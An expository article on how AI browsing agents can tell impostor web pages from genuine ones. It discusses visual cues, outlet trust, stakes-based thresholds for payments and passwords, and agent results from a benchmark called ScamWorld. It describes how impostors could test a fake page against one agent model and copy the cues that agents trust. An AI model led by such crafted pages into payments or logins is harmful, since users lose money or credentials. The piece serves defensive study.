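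Flaws in a copy can also reveal that it is fake. Lawrence recalls a financial company that showed him a printout of a fake browser window drawn inside a real one. Nobody in the company's information security department could spot the fake. Lawrence saw it immediately, because the outer window used the Windows Vista design and the inner one used Windows XP's.

ScamWorld offers a hint of the same effect. When Wu and colleagues removed fabricated reviews, seals and team pages from scam sites, agents detected the scams 5 percentage points less often and fell for them 5 points more often. Neither difference was statistically conclusive, but both suggest that the fake signs of trust may have helped agents recognize the scams.

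Flaws like these are stronger evidence that a page is fake than their absence is that it is real. In the illustrative table, a visible flaw raises the estimated probability of a fake from 30 to 81 percent, while a flawless page lowers it only to 26 percent. An agent should therefore stop when it finds such a flaw, but gain little confidence from not finding one.

One argument for trusting news mastheads is that models' opinions of outlets are mostly sound. In the masthead experiment, the main model ranked outlets much as professional raters do, and Liao and Cao consider most of its trust warranted. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also gave the Daily Mail a favourable score, although the rating service puts the paper in its low or questionable range.

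Even a perfect ranking would apply to the outlets and not to every page with their names on it. If *g* is the probability that a page is genuine, then:

P(accurate | masthead) = *g* × P(accurate | genuine) + (1 − *g*) × P(accurate | clone)

Suppose 95 percent of an outlet's real articles are accurate, compared with 10 percent of a clone's. If *g*, the probability that an article under the masthead is genuine, is 99.9 percent, the article has about a 95 percent chance of being accurate. If *g* is 70 percent, that chance drops to about 70 percent, even though the outlet is as reliable as before.

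### Attackers choose what to copy

The likelihood ratios for visual cues will change as impostors respond to what agents rely on. If agents start to trust a particular seal, impostors will have a reason to copy it, and its ratio will move towards 1. A match with the official address doesn't lose its value this way, because a copy of the site has a different domain.

Impostors can also choose the most influential cues. Liao and Cao ran a small test in which a page's appearance contradicted a text label in the same image. A serious broadsheet's look overrode the label in all six cases, while a tabloid look did so in only 2 of 12. Impostors can choose the words in a domain name just as easily, so Chiba and colleagues recommend getting independent evidence before treating a domain as safe or authorised.

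One flaw can also affect many agents at once. A fake page might deceive 100 of 1,000 human visitors, because people notice different things, but 1,000 copies of the same agent might nearly all accept the page or nearly all reject it. An impostor with access to that agent could find out which before publishing it.

Different models do not always share a flaw. On 105 ScamWorld tasks, models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions about whether to go ahead. That variety doesn't protect users of a product that runs on one model, but a developer who learns of a flaw can correct it for all of them in one update, which nobody can do for human visitors.

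### How much trust each use can bear

The acceptable level of suspicion depends on what the agent is about to do. Let *p* be the probability that the page is an impostor, *B* the benefit of going ahead if it is genuine, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if:

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The next table applies this rule to four uses. The losses are again illustrative, and real losses would depend on the user and the account.

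| Use | Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a menu or search box | Equal | 50% |
| Citing the page as a named outlet's work | 20 times | 4.8% |
| Making a payment | 100 times | 1.0% |
| Entering a password | 1,000 times | 0.1% |

On the page that the agent thinks has a 30 percent chance of being fake, the copied logo would be good enough only for finding a menu. A match with the official address would be good enough evidence of the site's identity for all four uses.

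When navigating a site, an agent can reasonably assume that a logo in the corner leads to the homepage, because a wrong guess usually wastes only one click. Whether to download a file or fill in a login form on the next page is a separate decision, and a mistake there could do much more harm.

Chromium treats "Should I trust the information on this site?" as a security decision, alongside whether to enter a password. But an agent can express doubt when it cites a page, which it can't do when it enters a password. For example, it could give the page's domain, say that the page carries Le Parisien's name, and add that it hasn't confirmed the connection. This would be more honest than crediting the newspaper, though some users would miss the caveat. If the agent can't confirm the outlet and the story matters, it should look for the report elsewhere.

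NIST, the US standards institute, calls a login method phishing-resistant only if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. An agent that studies a logo before typing a password is exercising the same kind of vigilance, so by analogy its care would not make the login phishing-resistant, however good its judgement. NIST also excludes one-time codes that somebody types in, because an impostor can pass them on to the real site.

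A fixed rule is safer here than the formula, because *p* is hard to estimate from a page that an attacker may have designed. If the agent can't match the page's address with one from an independent source, it should withhold the password and either ask the user or look for the real site.

The agents in ScamWorld were less careful with payments than with secrets, even after raising a concern. Once they had raised one, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 runs that involved a payment, but in only 3 of 360 that involved login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Among agents that voiced a concern and were deceived anyway, 317 of 354 gave the user's request as a reason for continuing. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the important terms of a transaction before the final step. An agent needs to do this even at a verified address, since a request to buy something doesn't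 authorise whatever fee the shop adds.

Agent developers already adjust trust to the stakes to some extent, mostly because of prompt injection. In October 2025, Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's security chief as recommending that the Atlas browser's agent use a person's logged-in accounts only for narrowly defined actions on "very trusted sites", and work logged out when a task didn't need those accounts. Google follows the same logic in requiring confirmations in Chrome. When OpenAI detects that an agent would send information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

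### When the owner is verified but the page is unsafe

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), an EV certificate verifies a site owner's identity but gives no assurance that the owner is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. A scam shop that trades under its own name, like some in ScamWorld, could therefore pass every identity check.

Attackers can also take over a genuine site. W3C warns that certificates don't guarantee that a site is free from attack or that its owner runs it safely. Mashood and Nabeel excluded about 11 percent of their malicious domains as probable takeovers. Such a site still has the correct address, so a password saved for it will match.

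In the ExampleCorp example, an address match reduced the chance of an impostor to about 0.04 percent. If attackers controlled the content of one in 200 genuine pages, again an illustrative figure, the remaining risk would be about 0.5 percent, more than ten times as high. Further checks of the address would not lower that risk. An agent paying a bill at example.com should therefore still compare the payee and amount with the user's own records, and stop if the bank details have changed unexpectedly.
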